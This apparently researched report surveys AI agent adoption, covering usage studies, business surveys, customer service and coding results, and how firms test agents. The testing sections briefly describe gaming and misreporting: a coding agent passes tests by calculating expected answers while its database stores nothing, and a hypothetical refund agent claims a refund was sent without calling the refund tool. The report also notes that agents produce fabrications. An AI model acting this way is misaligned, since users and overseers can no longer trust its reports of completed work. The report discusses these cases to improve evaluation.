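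Users delegated other consequential actions more often. They asked Comet's agent to complete job applications in 2.31% of queries, to send social media or text messages in 1.39%, and to send messages or connection requests on professional networks in 1.12%. In this period, a mistake by the agent was more likely to embarrass a user in front of an employer or contact than to spend the user's money.

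Shops can also refuse to deal with agents. Amazon's website received 3.5% of agentic queries, more than any other shop. PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* reports that Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 and that a federal court blocked Comet's agents from password-protected Amazon accounts in March 2026. Perplexity appealed. Customers generally need an account to place an order, so a ruling like this can prevent purchases even by an agent that handles the web pages perfectly.

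Yang and colleagues report that use shifted over time from travel and media towards productivity, learning and careers. They compared each user's first agentic query with all agentic queries. Each user has only one first query, but heavy users contribute many queries to the full set, so part of the shift could be a difference in what heavy and light users prefer. Yang and colleagues also give two possible reasons for a small rise in educational use: the school year began during the study, and Perplexity was promoting Comet on campuses.

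### Perplexity Computer and the 87% time saving

In February 2026 Perplexity released Computer, an agent that can browse, run code, create documents and hand parts of a job to other agents. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the company's search product. People tend to give harder jobs to an agent, which would distort a simple comparison, so the researchers sampled 10,000 cases in which the same person had sent almost exactly the same opening request to both products.

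Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session and Search for 33 seconds. The median was 9 minutes for Computer and 14 seconds for Search. The Computer data covers only sessions in which the agent ran code, created a file or took some other action, so the averages leave out its quick answers. Computer paused for the user in 38% of sessions, most often to ask for approval. Users stopped it in 3.7% of sessions, about the same rate as for Search.

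The best-known result is that Computer cut the time for a task from 269 minutes to 36, a saving of 87%. The researchers estimated the 269 minutes from Computer's traces, without timing anyone doing the tasks, by assigning each action the time they thought a professional would need to do it by hand. A terminal command counted as 5 minutes, an edit to a file as 10 and a new file as 15. The 36 minutes are the average running time plus a flat 10 minutes for writing the request and reviewing the result.

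This method makes an inefficient agent appear to save more time. If Computer writes ten files where a person would write two, the estimate of how long a person would take rises by two hours. The method also assumes that everyone who gave Search the request would otherwise have done the whole job by hand, though some probably only wanted an answer.

When the researchers tested their assumptions, a language model given only the request estimated a similar average human time of 227 minutes. Agents would still save time if the researchers had overstated the human times almost sevenfold, or if review took 24 times as long as they assumed. But they varied these two assumptions separately. If people needed only a third of the assumed time, about 90 minutes, the saving would disappear once review took a little over an hour.

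In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford compared 48 workers with four agent systems on 16 tasks. The agents were 88% to 97% faster than the average worker, but their work was lower in quality and sometimes contained fabrications. Using AI to automate tasks slowed workers by 17.7%, largely because they had to check and debug the output.

*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* also reports better quality for Computer than for Search, based on what users did next. Users showed clear dissatisfaction, for example by correcting the product or asking again, after 1.3% of Computer's responses and 2.9% of Search's. PPC Land objects that someone who accepts a polished but wrong report counts as satisfied. There is some reason to worry about this, because requests to revise or verify the output made up nearly the same share of follow-ups in Computer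 (24.6%) as in Search (23.6%), even though Computer had done far more work. Users may also have checked results outside Perplexity, which its logs would not show.

The evidence that agents help people work outside their own field is weaker than the evidence that they save time. On average, 59% of Computer queries fell outside the user's main occupation, compared with 50% of Search queries. However, the researchers inferred each person's occupation from their most common Search topic. Search queries will therefore match that occupation more often than Computer queries will, even if the agent does nothing to broaden anyone's work.

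PPC Land notes that three of the study's four authors work for Perplexity and that the early users were disproportionately power users and paying subscribers. The study is good evidence that these customers gave Computer long, varied jobs and usually let it finish. It is much weaker evidence of how much time they saved, and it does not establish that the work was correct. Only 7.9% of the matched sessions used a connection to an outside application, which suggests that Computer did much of its work without using customers' other software.

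### Consumer agents in late 2026

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 for tasks such as building a financial model or buying the ingredients for a dinner party. The Information, citing a person with knowledge of the effort, reported that it peaked around launch at four million paying weekly users, about 11% of ChatGPT's paying weekly users. OpenAI missed its goal of getting 10% of all ChatGPT weekly users to use it. Within months the number of users fell below one million, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users*. People did not know that it existed or what to use it for, and it had problems with speed, reliability and security. OpenAI turned to narrower agents, including one that researches products and recommends them.

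OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, lasted an even shorter time. It launched on macOS in October 2025, and Reuters' *OpenAI launches AI browser Atlas* (2025) reported that versions for Windows and phones were expected soon. Oreskovic (2025), in *OpenAI unveils its Atlas web browser in a bid to supplant Google*, described Atlas as an attempt to make ChatGPT the starting point for going online. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about OpenAI's new browser* questioned why anyone would switch when ChatGPT already worked in their existing browser.

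In July 2026 OpenAI announced that Atlas would stop working on 9 August, less than ten months after its launch. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directs users to the ChatGPT desktop app and an extension for Google's Chrome browser, and gives no user numbers for Atlas. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) describes the change as a reshuffle, since the desktop app has its own browser that can log into accounts and download files. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Atlas browser after just eight months*, ChatGPT can also click, type and move files across a user's applications in the background. International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* (2026) reports that by October the Chrome extension could read open tabs, fill in forms and send messages. OpenAI dropped Atlas but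 kept the agent features, which fits Platformer's doubt that people wanted a new browser.

OpenAI's agents for coding and office work grew over the same months. Codex passed 5 million weekly users at the end of May 2026 and reached roughly 8 million by mid-July. The Next Web (2026) puts Codex and ChatGPT Work, a new agent for office tasks, at about 10 million users combined, mostly from Codex. These are OpenAI's own counts, and a weekly user may have run an agent only once. More than a million people were using Codex for work outside software, which exceeds the last reported audience for ChatGPT Agent.

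Other consumer agents remain on offer, with much less information about their use:

- Comet has been open to everyone since October 2025. Perplexity's detailed figures end that same month, just before a major update to the agent.
- Anthropic offers a Claude extension for Chrome. In October 2026 it also introduced Claude Duet, an experimental service that checks connected applications, prepares briefings and continues delegated tasks while the user is away, as *Work Agents* (2026) describes.
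- Google has built its Gemini assistant into Chrome. Perplexity's studies do not cover it, and Chrome's huge user base says little about how many people let Gemini act on web pages.
- OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people can run on their own computers. No single company holds the traces of everyone who uses it, so a full count would be difficult even if every model developer published its records.

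According to the available figures, millions of people have tried consumer agents. But the only large product with earlier and later user counts reported lost most of its users, and the best-documented agent seldom made purchases. Both findings date from 2025 or the first weeks of 2026, so they may understate what newer products do.

### Counting 177,436 agent tools

Data on published tools covers more than any one company's product. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examines tools offered through MCP servers, the programs that connect agents to outside software. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, the site's equivalent of a bookmark, and added entries from Smithery, a directory of MCP servers. Stein then used a language model to remove entries that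 were not working servers or did not list their tools. This cut 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026.

The same model sorted the tools into three classes. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it or plan, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. In the refund example, looking up the order is perception and registering the return is action. Fourteen experts each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's classification 81% of the time.

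To estimate use, Stein collected monthly download counts from two large public libraries of software packages, where only 3,854 of the servers appeared. The share of downloads going to action tools rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mainly because of tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a blog post on the same research, gives 24% as the starting point. Several of its other figures also differ slightly from the paper's, probably because it used an earlier version of the data.

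The download data show an increase, but two features of the method make it hard to interpret. MCP was new in November 2024, so the starting share reflects a small number of early servers. Monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. Stein also counted each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. A server for browser control may list clicking, typing and scrolling as separate tools, so one installation can add many "uses" of action tools even if the agent mostly reads web pages.

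Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service together made up 18% of the tools but only 5% of server downloads. Software had a much smaller lead in Anthropic's API sample, with nearly half of tool calls. Much of the difference is probably because programmers install tools by downloading packages and office workers usually don't. IT tools made up 80% of use in Smithery's own counts, which include servers that people reach over the internet without downloading them.

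### Why a download is not a use

A download count shows how many times people or automated processes fetched a copy of a server, not how often agents used it. A developer who installs a server, tries it once and forgets about it can add one download, the same as a company that installs one copy and has its agents call it a million times. A company that starts every coding agent on a fresh virtual machine may download the same server hundreds of times a day.

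The libraries' download counts leave out copies that a company stores on its own systems, servers that run remotely, and the ready-made connections that a user can switch on inside a chatbot. Someone who doesn't program would normally use one of those ready-made connections to link an agent to a calendar. Stein warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers are piloting, rather than what companies rely on every day.

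The study misses private tools because their owners do not publish them. A shop that builds an MCP server for its order database has good reason not to share it on GitHub. Tools that institutions use internally for patient records or bank transfers are also unpublished. The study therefore gives a lower bound on what agents can do, and it probably understates business use more than use in software development, where publishing code is normal.

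Even the number of published tools is becoming a poor guide to human effort or demand, because an agent can write a server in minutes. Stein looked for signs of coding agents in the first month of each server's history, such as a credit to Claude Code in the record of changes. The share of new servers with such signs rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

### Agent payments

The number of published MCP servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's post, which counts only to January 2026, reports an increase from 46 to over 1,200. Many of these servers handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer can be impossible to reverse.

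The number of payment servers grew about 34-fold, while the total number of tools in the collection grew about 36-fold over the same months. The comparison is approximate because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools, but it suggests that payments did not become a much larger part of the field.

Most action tools support occupations in which decisions have medium stakes, such as managing computer systems, according to ratings from a US government survey of workers. Financial occupations had more action tools than expected for occupations with such high-stakes decisions. Published tools for medicine tended to handle less consequential parts of the job, such as processing images rather than prescribing drugs.

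None of these figures measures how much money agents move. A payment server may never be used to make a payment, and the Comet logs, which do record requests, show few purchases. The Institute developed its monitoring with the Bank of England, which wants early warning if agents start moving enough money to unsettle markets or payment systems. Stein proposes tracking agents' share of all financial transactions, which would require banks and payment companies to identify which of their customers' payments were made by agents.

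## Business adoption: what surveys and company reports show

A company's usage records cover only its own customers. Surveys can also include businesses that use another supplier's agents, or none, but they record only what a manager believes or chooses to report. In surveys from 2026, the share of organisations using agents ranges from about a tenth to nearly three-quarters, mainly because researchers asked different people about different stages of use.

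### What the surveys asked, and whom

The most quoted figure comes from the consultancy McKinsey (2025), which found that 62% of respondents' organisations were at least experimenting with AI agents. That total consists of 39% that had only begun to experiment and 23% that were "scaling" agents, meaning they were expanding their use in at least one business function, such as IT or marketing.

Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) repeated the survey in May and June 2026 with 1,719 respondents (*The state of AI in 2026*). They defined agents as AI systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. The sample covers 97 countries, and 36% of respondents work for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

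The accounting and consulting firm KPMG surveys US executives every quarter, and its figure for the third quarter of 2026 is also 62%. For *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026*, Anthropic and the research firm Material surveyed over 500 technical leaders. The US Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of US businesses every two weeks, and its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports the results for December 2025 to May 2026. The survey question covers AI of any kind, so the results include businesses that use only a chatbot.

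| Source | Respondents | What counts as a yes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | US businesses of all sizes | Using AI of any kind | 17–20% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more | At least experimenting with agents | 73% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | The same large organisations | Scaling agents in at least one function | 40% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Smaller organisations | At least experimenting with agents | 59% |
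| Tinkoff and colleagues | The same smaller organisations | Scaling agents in at least one function | 22% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Organisations of all sizes | Scaling agents in IT, the leading function | 12% |
| KPMG | US executives | Building, testing or deploying agents | 62% |
| Anthropic | Technical leaders | Deploying agents for multi-stage work | 57% |

In McKinsey's data, the share of large organisations scaling their use of AI agents rose from 27% in 2025 to 40% in 2026, while the share at least experimenting with them rose only from 70% to 73%. Large companies that had been trying agents out evidently began to use them more widely. Smaller organisations hardly changed on either measure.

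A company counts as "scaling" agents even if it has only extended one agent within one department. No more than 12% of respondents reported scaling agents in any one function, compared with a maximum of 10% a year earlier.

KPMG describes its 62% in one passage as executives "reporting deployment of AI agents" and in another as organisations "building, testing, or deploying" them. A company with only a prototype fits the second description but not the first. The broader wording is therefore safer, and the figure cannot be read as the share of companies that have agents in use.

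The quarterly rise from 53% to 62% is also uncertain. The earlier of those two surveys had 204 respondents, according to KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026). With two random samples of that size, the margin of error on the difference would be nearly 10 percentage points, which is more than the rise itself, and executives who answer a consultant's survey aren't a random sample. The larger jump KPMG reported in 2025, from 11% to 42% in six months, is too big to be chance. But the 42% came from 130 leaders of organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, according to Lichtenberg's *From 'fear factor' to 'cognitive fatigue'* (2025).

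### Why the official figure is so much lower

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18% of US firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. That figure counts every firm equally, and most US firms are small. When firms are weighted by number of employees, the share is 32%. Both figures include all kinds of AI, so the shares for agents alone can't be higher.

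Adoption estimates also depend on who in the company responds. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18% figure for firms with a survey of individuals, in which about 41% reported using generative AI for work. A survey of senior leaders produced a much higher figure still. Workers are concentrated in larger firms, which explains part of the difference. Some workers probably also use AI without the knowledge of the person who answers for the company.

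The Census Bureau broadened its question about business use of AI in November 2025. It had asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services", and it now asks about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bookkeeper's use of AI might count only under the new wording, so a chart that joins the two series overstates growth. Use has risen slowly under the new question. It was just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed's summary of a paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis.

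Companies that sell agents, or advice about them, benefit from high adoption figures, because an executive who reads that most competitors have deployed agents has a reason to buy some. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* appears on a page that also advertises the firm's AI agents and its alliance with Anthropic. Anthropic's own survey report describes agents as "an essential part" of a company's technology, although only 16% of respondents ran agents on processes that cross several teams.

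These sponsors also publish unflattering results. But a finding that companies spend heavily and gain little is also useful to a consultancy, because it can sell those companies help to improve their returns.

### Financial results

Survey results on the value of AI depend on the wording of the question as much as results on its use do. KPMG's *Global leaders prioritize AI investment despite economic uncertainty* (2026), a press release about a survey in 20 countries, reports that nearly two-thirds of companies see "meaningful business value" from their AI investment. KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q1 2026* (2026), which gives the full results, reports that 95% have an AI strategy but only 8% report an established return on investment. These findings are compatible, because an executive can see value in a tool without being able to show that it earned back its cost.

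Tinkoff and colleagues found that 37% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same share as in 2025 despite the wider use of agents. Only about 6% attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and called its effect significant. Yet 80% said AI had made them personally more productive.

Of the respondents who use AI in their own jobs, 72% were executives or senior managers. Among these senior respondents, 31% reported some harm from AI, such as mental fatigue or pressure to take on more work, compared with 47% of middle managers and ordinary employees. A survey with a larger share of junior respondents would probably give a less favorable picture of how agents affect daily work.

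Executives have overestimated how often AI would shrink their workforces. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected it to do so within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. The share expecting cuts in the coming year has still risen to 39%. Businesses have predicted their own use of AI more accurately. In late 2025, over 20% told the Census Bureau that they expected to be using it within six months, which was very close to the actual figure.

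### What worked at 58 companies

Peck (2026) reports in *AI's anti-change agents* that executives think most companies have bought AI tools without working out what to do next. In November 2026, Anthropic published interviews at 58 of its US customers that give more detail on this problem. Its economists recorded almost 300 uses of AI, including simple assistants as well as agents. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, the economists chose companies for variety, from trucking firms to hedge funds, rather than to represent the economy.

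About 55% of the uses increased output or improved quality, and about 19% had so far produced no business value, according to AI Founders' *AI se vyplatila tam, kde firmy přestavěly organizaci* (2026), a Czech article that relays The Decoder's reading of the results. 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account, gives the same 55% and adds that 19% cut costs and 7% mainly benefited employees. It describes these as shares of the uses with a clear benefit, but they are more likely shares of all uses, because they add up to 100% with the 19% that produced no business value.

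In about a quarter of the uses that produced no value, checking the output took up the time AI had saved. The true failure rate could well be higher than 19%, because interviewees judged their own projects and may not have mentioned those they had dropped.

The most valuable uses went with different kinds of reorganisation. Some companies gave one employee responsibility for a whole workflow that several people had shared. Others moved staff to work that models could not take over, such as reviewing code, making strategic decisions or judging how to approach a sale. Tools that fitted into existing routines, such as help with presentations or quick questions about data, were easy to introduce but mostly made little difference. An operations director at a hotel services company explained that individual employees have no authority to change how work is done.

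Value may lead to reorganisation as well as follow from it, because companies are more willing to rebuild a department around a tool that already looks promising. The same uncertainty applies to McKinsey's data. Nearly three-quarters of its 92 "high performers" had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of other respondents, but a company with a successful product has more reason and more money to redesign them.

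#### What stood in the way

The Decoder counted how often each obstacle appeared in Anthropic's results. The most common was too much AI output to review, with 49 mentions, followed by staff resistance with 43 and the need for expert checking and testing with 42. Sceptical customers were mentioned 13 times and regulation four times.

AI Founders argue that a better model lengthens the review queue because it produces more. That holds only if each item takes as long to check as before. A model that makes fewer mistakes, or shows clearly where it is unsure, could shorten the queue. At present, a heavy user can create work for colleagues in seconds. Interviewees described "Claude grenades", long AI-generated messages that recipients have to decipher, including seven pages of instructions one employee sent to an IT team.

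Some companies shelved tools that worked. *AI系統做得出來卻推不動，Anthropic 訪58家企業揭自動化卡關原因* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, attributes this to staff opposition, an uneven division of work and a lack of supporting measures. One law firm went back to its old process after employees objected. The intended users hardly used a law firm's centrally built automations, which Anthropic's report calls "zombie" applications.

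Employees can have good reasons to resist. Reviewers get more work for the same pay, and people fear surveillance or losing their jobs. One executive found that staff were hiding how much time AI saved them because they wanted to spend ten hours a week walking the dog. Time saved this way doesn't show up in the company's accounts, which may help explain why many of McKinsey's respondents feel more productive but few see an effect on profit.

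Two-thirds of the companies had reduced hiring because of AI, and nine had cut back on outsourcing, but only two had laid off workers after automating their jobs.

#### Software that employees build themselves

Coding agents let people without programming experience write their own tools. For example, a quality inspector at a chemical plant built a program that monitors filtration rates. Anthropic's researchers could categorise about 100 of these programs. Around 80% automated tasks people had done by hand, and 20% replaced existing software.

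Building software in-house can appear to save a lot of money. One team built a deal-tracking tool instead of paying $10,000 a year for a product, and another rebuilt an old application that would have cost $250,000 to replace. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents.

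Companies also have to maintain these tools, including after the people who built them leave. The operations director of a large law firm planned to build a recruitment dashboard this way but gave up after working out the full cost. A company that builds a tool instead of buying one therefore saves at most the price of the product it didn't buy.

### Customer service: from announcement to result

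Outside software, customer service is the business use of agents with the longest public record of promises and results. It is still a small part of recorded agent use. In McKinsey's survey, at most 9% of respondents reported scaling agents in service operations, which include customer care.

Among respondents whose organisations use AI in service operations, nearly 40% said it had lowered the function's costs over the past year, one of the highest shares for any function. Most of them reported a reduction of 10% or less.

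The best-known claim comes from Klarna, a Swedish payments company, which announced in February 2024 that an assistant built with OpenAI's technology had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. Klarna said this was two-thirds of its customer service chats and equal to the work of 700 full-time employees. It expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human, but it kept the assistant and continued to expand its use of AI. In November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 employees and had saved the company $60 million.

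The comparison with 700 or 853 employees may overstate the company's savings. It converts a number of chats into jobs, but the chats an assistant can complete are probably easier than the ones it passes on. If employees are left with the disputes and suspected fraud, their average conversation will take longer than before.

Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, said in a 2025 podcast interview that the company had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 with the help of Agentforce, its platform for building agents. Salesforce later explained that it had moved hundreds of these people to other jobs, such as sales, so the number of dismissals was smaller than the reduction.

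In December 2025 The Information reported that Salesforce executives had less confidence in large language models than a year earlier. The company was making Agentforce rely more on fixed rules because models sometimes skipped instructions. For a refund, for example, ordinary software might check the return deadline while the model only conducts the conversation.

Both companies stood to gain from their first announcements, since Salesforce sells the product it described and Klarna was preparing to list on the stock market. Their later statements are more credible because they served the companies' interests less, but they are still the companies' own accounts. A customer who gives up on an AI agent and never calls back can look like a resolved case. A fair test would randomly assign similar customers to an AI agent or a person and count how many had to make contact again.

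### More code, but how much more software?

Programming offers better measurements, because every proposed change to a program leaves a record. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes that a colleague reviews) per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reverted did not rise.

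Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not increase to match.

Both findings can be true because they concern different stages. A release usually combines many code changes, which someone must first review, test together and judge worth shipping. If activity rose by the full 180% while releases rose by 30%, each release would involve a little over twice as much activity as before. Some of the extra activity could make releases larger or better, and some could be work that users never notice.

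Chen and Stratton (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* that coding agents raised productivity, but reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. They studied 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms. The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so the researchers could compare changes at firms that had just adopted them with those at firms that had not yet.

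This also suggests why reversions need not rise. If reviewers catch more faults before a change enters the shared code, fewer changes have to be undone later, but the reviewers' time then limits how much the company can ship. Review would then explain both the steady quality and the slow growth in releases.

Anthropic compared 192 of its engineers who adopted agents with 74 who did not, and found that the adopters added much more code. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, agent-written code was deleted or reverted no more often than human-written code, which agrees with He and colleagues' finding on reversions. The engineers chose when to adopt agents, so the most capable or enthusiastic may have started first.

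A low reversion rate is a limited measure of quality, because developers revert changes that break something but often leave harmless, useless features in place. Developers told to double their output could also have split the same work into more pull requests. The evidence is therefore strong that agents increase the amount of code, fairly strong that this code causes no surge of obvious failures, and weak that customers receive proportionally better software.

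### Gartner's forecast of cancelled projects

In June 2025 the research and advisory company Gartner predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls. This is a forecast with more than a year left to run, though other writers sometimes quote it as a measured failure rate.

All the reasons Gartner gave appear in the 2026 surveys. About one in five of McKinsey's respondents said that operating costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI. Only 26% of organisations could see in real time what it cost to run AI at scale, according to KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026). The 19% of uses without value in Anthropic's interviews are obvious candidates for cancellation, though some may need more time.

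So far, companies show no sign of abandoning agents altogether. In McKinsey's survey, the share of large organisations that do not use them fell from 30% in 2025 to 27% in 2026. This is consistent with the forecast, because a company can cancel four out of ten projects and still have more agents than before.

None of these surveys follows individual projects, so they cannot confirm or refute Gartner's figure. McKinsey is well placed to collect some of the evidence, because 552 people answered its survey in both years and could report which of their earlier projects still exist. The count would have to separate a two-week trial that ended on schedule from an agent that a company withdrew after customers had come to depend on it.

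## How companies test the agents they put to work

Adoption surveys show whether a company has agents, but seldom how it tested them. The most detailed evidence on testing comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed the teams behind 20 agents and surveyed 306 people who build agents. The main results cover only the 86 survey responses about agents in a pilot or in production, meaning in regular use.

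### What builders of agents reported in 2025

The interviewed teams' work included insurance claims, chemical data, software maintenance and voice services for cars. Pan and colleagues found the teams through professional contacts and industry events, and distributed the survey at similar events, in an online course and on social media. They looked for agents that had reached real users, so the results describe projects that reached that stage. All survey questions were optional, and some figures are based on very few answers.

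| Finding | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey respondents |
| The agent takes fewer than 5 steps | 47% | The same 60 |
| The team uses a model as supplied, without training it further | 70% | 20 interviewed teams |
| The team has no set of test tasks with expected results | 75% | 20 interviewed teams |
| People check the agent's output | 74% | 31 survey respondents |
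| A second model checks the output | 52% | The same 31 |
| Core technical performance is the greatest difficulty | 38% | 29 survey respondents |

Short runs limit how far errors can build up. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and errors are independent, it completes 10 steps without a mistake 82% of the time but 50 steps only 36% of the time. Most of the interviewed teams also fixed the order of the work in advance. One AI agent for insurance always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, then identifies risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox.

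Prototypes and research systems in the survey ran for more steps than released agents. Pan and colleagues conclude that teams deliberately restrict autonomy before release. Another explanation may be that designs with long runs are less likely to be released, and the survey can't separate the two.

Fourteen of the 20 interviewed teams (70%) used models as supplied. Two of them said the models already met their needs. Others avoided fine-tuning (training a model further on their own examples) because it takes a lot of work and they would have to repeat it for each new model.

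Respondents could select several methods, so the 74% figure shows only that people take part in the checking, not that they do most of it. Pan and colleagues nevertheless summarise it as teams that depend "primarily" on human evaluation. The figure represents 23 of 31 respondents, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. It also includes both experts marking an agent's work during development and staff approving its suggestions in daily use.

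People do so much of the checking because most office work, unlike code, has no quick automatic test. The team behind an insurance agent may learn of a mistake only when a patient's approval is delayed or someone loses money. Only 39% of respondents had compared their agent with existing software or human work. Of those who had assessed an alternative, 83% preferred the agent, which isn't surprising since their agents had already made it to release.

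Reliability was the main difficulty, though the survey measured it as part of "core technical performance", a category that also includes speed and the ability to serve more users. The interviews support the narrower conclusion about reliability. Teams described test sets that covered too few situations, errors that became more common as tasks grew complex, and older company systems whose security rules restricted what the agent could do.

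#### Which findings later models may have overtaken

The strongest models the interviewed teams named were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, all from 2025. The limit of 10 steps is the finding most likely to be out of date. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) describes a system at DBS Bank that uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, though people remain responsible for the final analysis. Such a chain must take far more than 10 steps. But one bank is weak evidence about the average company, and the coding sessions in SWE-chat averaged only about nine tool calls per user prompt in 2026, so the longest runs have probably grown much more than ordinary ones.

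Companies still seem to prefer using models as supplied, without fine-tuning. PayPal fine-tuned a small model for its shopping agent but did not gain enough accuracy, Marshall reports in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (2026). The company later decided to fine-tune less, for the same reason Pan's interviewees gave.

People have also continued to check agents' work. In a survey by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, people verified 69% of agents' decisions. This is a share of decisions, while the 74% is a share of teams, so comparing them can't show a trend.

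### Testing a refund agent, from past cases to full release

Companies can test an agent in a series of steps, each closer to real use than the last. Suppose the shop from the first section, which receives 2,000 return requests a week, wants an agent to take over refunds that its employees now handle. The shop's figures in this section are invented.

#### Past cases with agreed answers

The shop picks 100 closed requests and reconstructs what the agent would have seen at the time: the customer's message, the order record, the date and the policy. Two experienced employees independently decide the right outcome for each, such as a refund of $54.04 to the original card, a refusal because the deadline has passed, or a transfer to a person. If they disagree, the shop clarifies its rule or drops the case. The agreed outcome can differ from the original one, because employees make mistakes.

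The agent then works through the cases on a copy of the order database, and a program compares the copy with the agreed outcome, as in τ-bench. *Agentic AI Reliability* (Vudathala, 2026) points out that a good final answer does not prove that the work was correct. For example, the agent could write "your refund is on its way" without having called the refund tool.

Huxiu's *Agent 评测，正在成为 AI 产品的新分水岭* (2026), a Chinese guide for practitioners, recommends starting with 50 to 200 test cases that cover the core business and the most serious risks. It advises teams to list forbidden actions instead of prescribing one correct sequence of steps, because an agent can often reach the right result in several ways. The refund agent would fail a case if it opened another customer's order, even if it refunded the right amount to the right card.

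Companies usually build their test sets from real records. Among the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed, five had built test sets. Four of them adapted existing data such as logs and support tickets, and the fifth wrote its cases from scratch with experts. In regulated fields without public data, collecting and labelling cases took months. A public benchmark can help a shop choose a model, but it doesn't cover the shop's own rules, such as its refund policy.

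An agent that passes all 100 test cases could still have a true failure rate as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level, if the cases were a random sample. For the shop, that would be 60 failed requests a week. The limit is about 6% with 50 cases and 1.5% with 200. The shop should also run each case several times to measure consistency with pass^k.

More test cases will not help if they all share the same gap. Lorica's *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (2026) retells an example from the computer scientist Ion Stoica, who also worked on *Measuring Agents in Production*. A coding agent made a simple database about six times faster and passed its tests, but the database no longer stored anything. The test data followed a predictable pattern, so the program calculated the expected answers instead. If every past request that mentioned damage had ended in a refund, an agent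 that refunded anyone who typed "damaged" would pass the shop's test. The shop therefore needs cases in which the right answer is to refuse or ask for a photograph.

#### Expert review

The database check can't show whether the agent explained the policy correctly or was rude to the customer, so employees read the conversations and mark them against a checklist. The checklist covers whether the agent confirmed who the customer was, stated the right deadline, and waited for consent before registering the return.

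At least some conversations should go to two reviewers who can't see each other's marks. If two experienced employees disagree about whether an answer was acceptable, the agent's instructions are probably unclear on that point too.

Time is the obstacle, because annotators needed 20 minutes per trace for the simulated shop in the first section. At that rate, 100 conversations would take about 33 hours, and the shop would have to repeat the work after every change to the agent.

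#### A second model as judge

To save time, the shop gives the checklist, the policy and each conversation to a second language model and asks for a verdict with reasons. Before relying on these verdicts, the shop has to compare them with its employees' verdicts. Suppose employees have marked 200 conversations and found faults in 20 of them.

| Employees' verdict | Judge approves | Judge flags a fault |
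|---|---|---|
| No fault (180 conversations) | 171 | 9 |
| Fault (20 conversations) | 6 | 14 |

The judge catches 70% of faulty conversations and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. These figures are more informative than its 92.5% agreement rate with the employees, because a judge that approved every conversation would agree with them 90% of the time.

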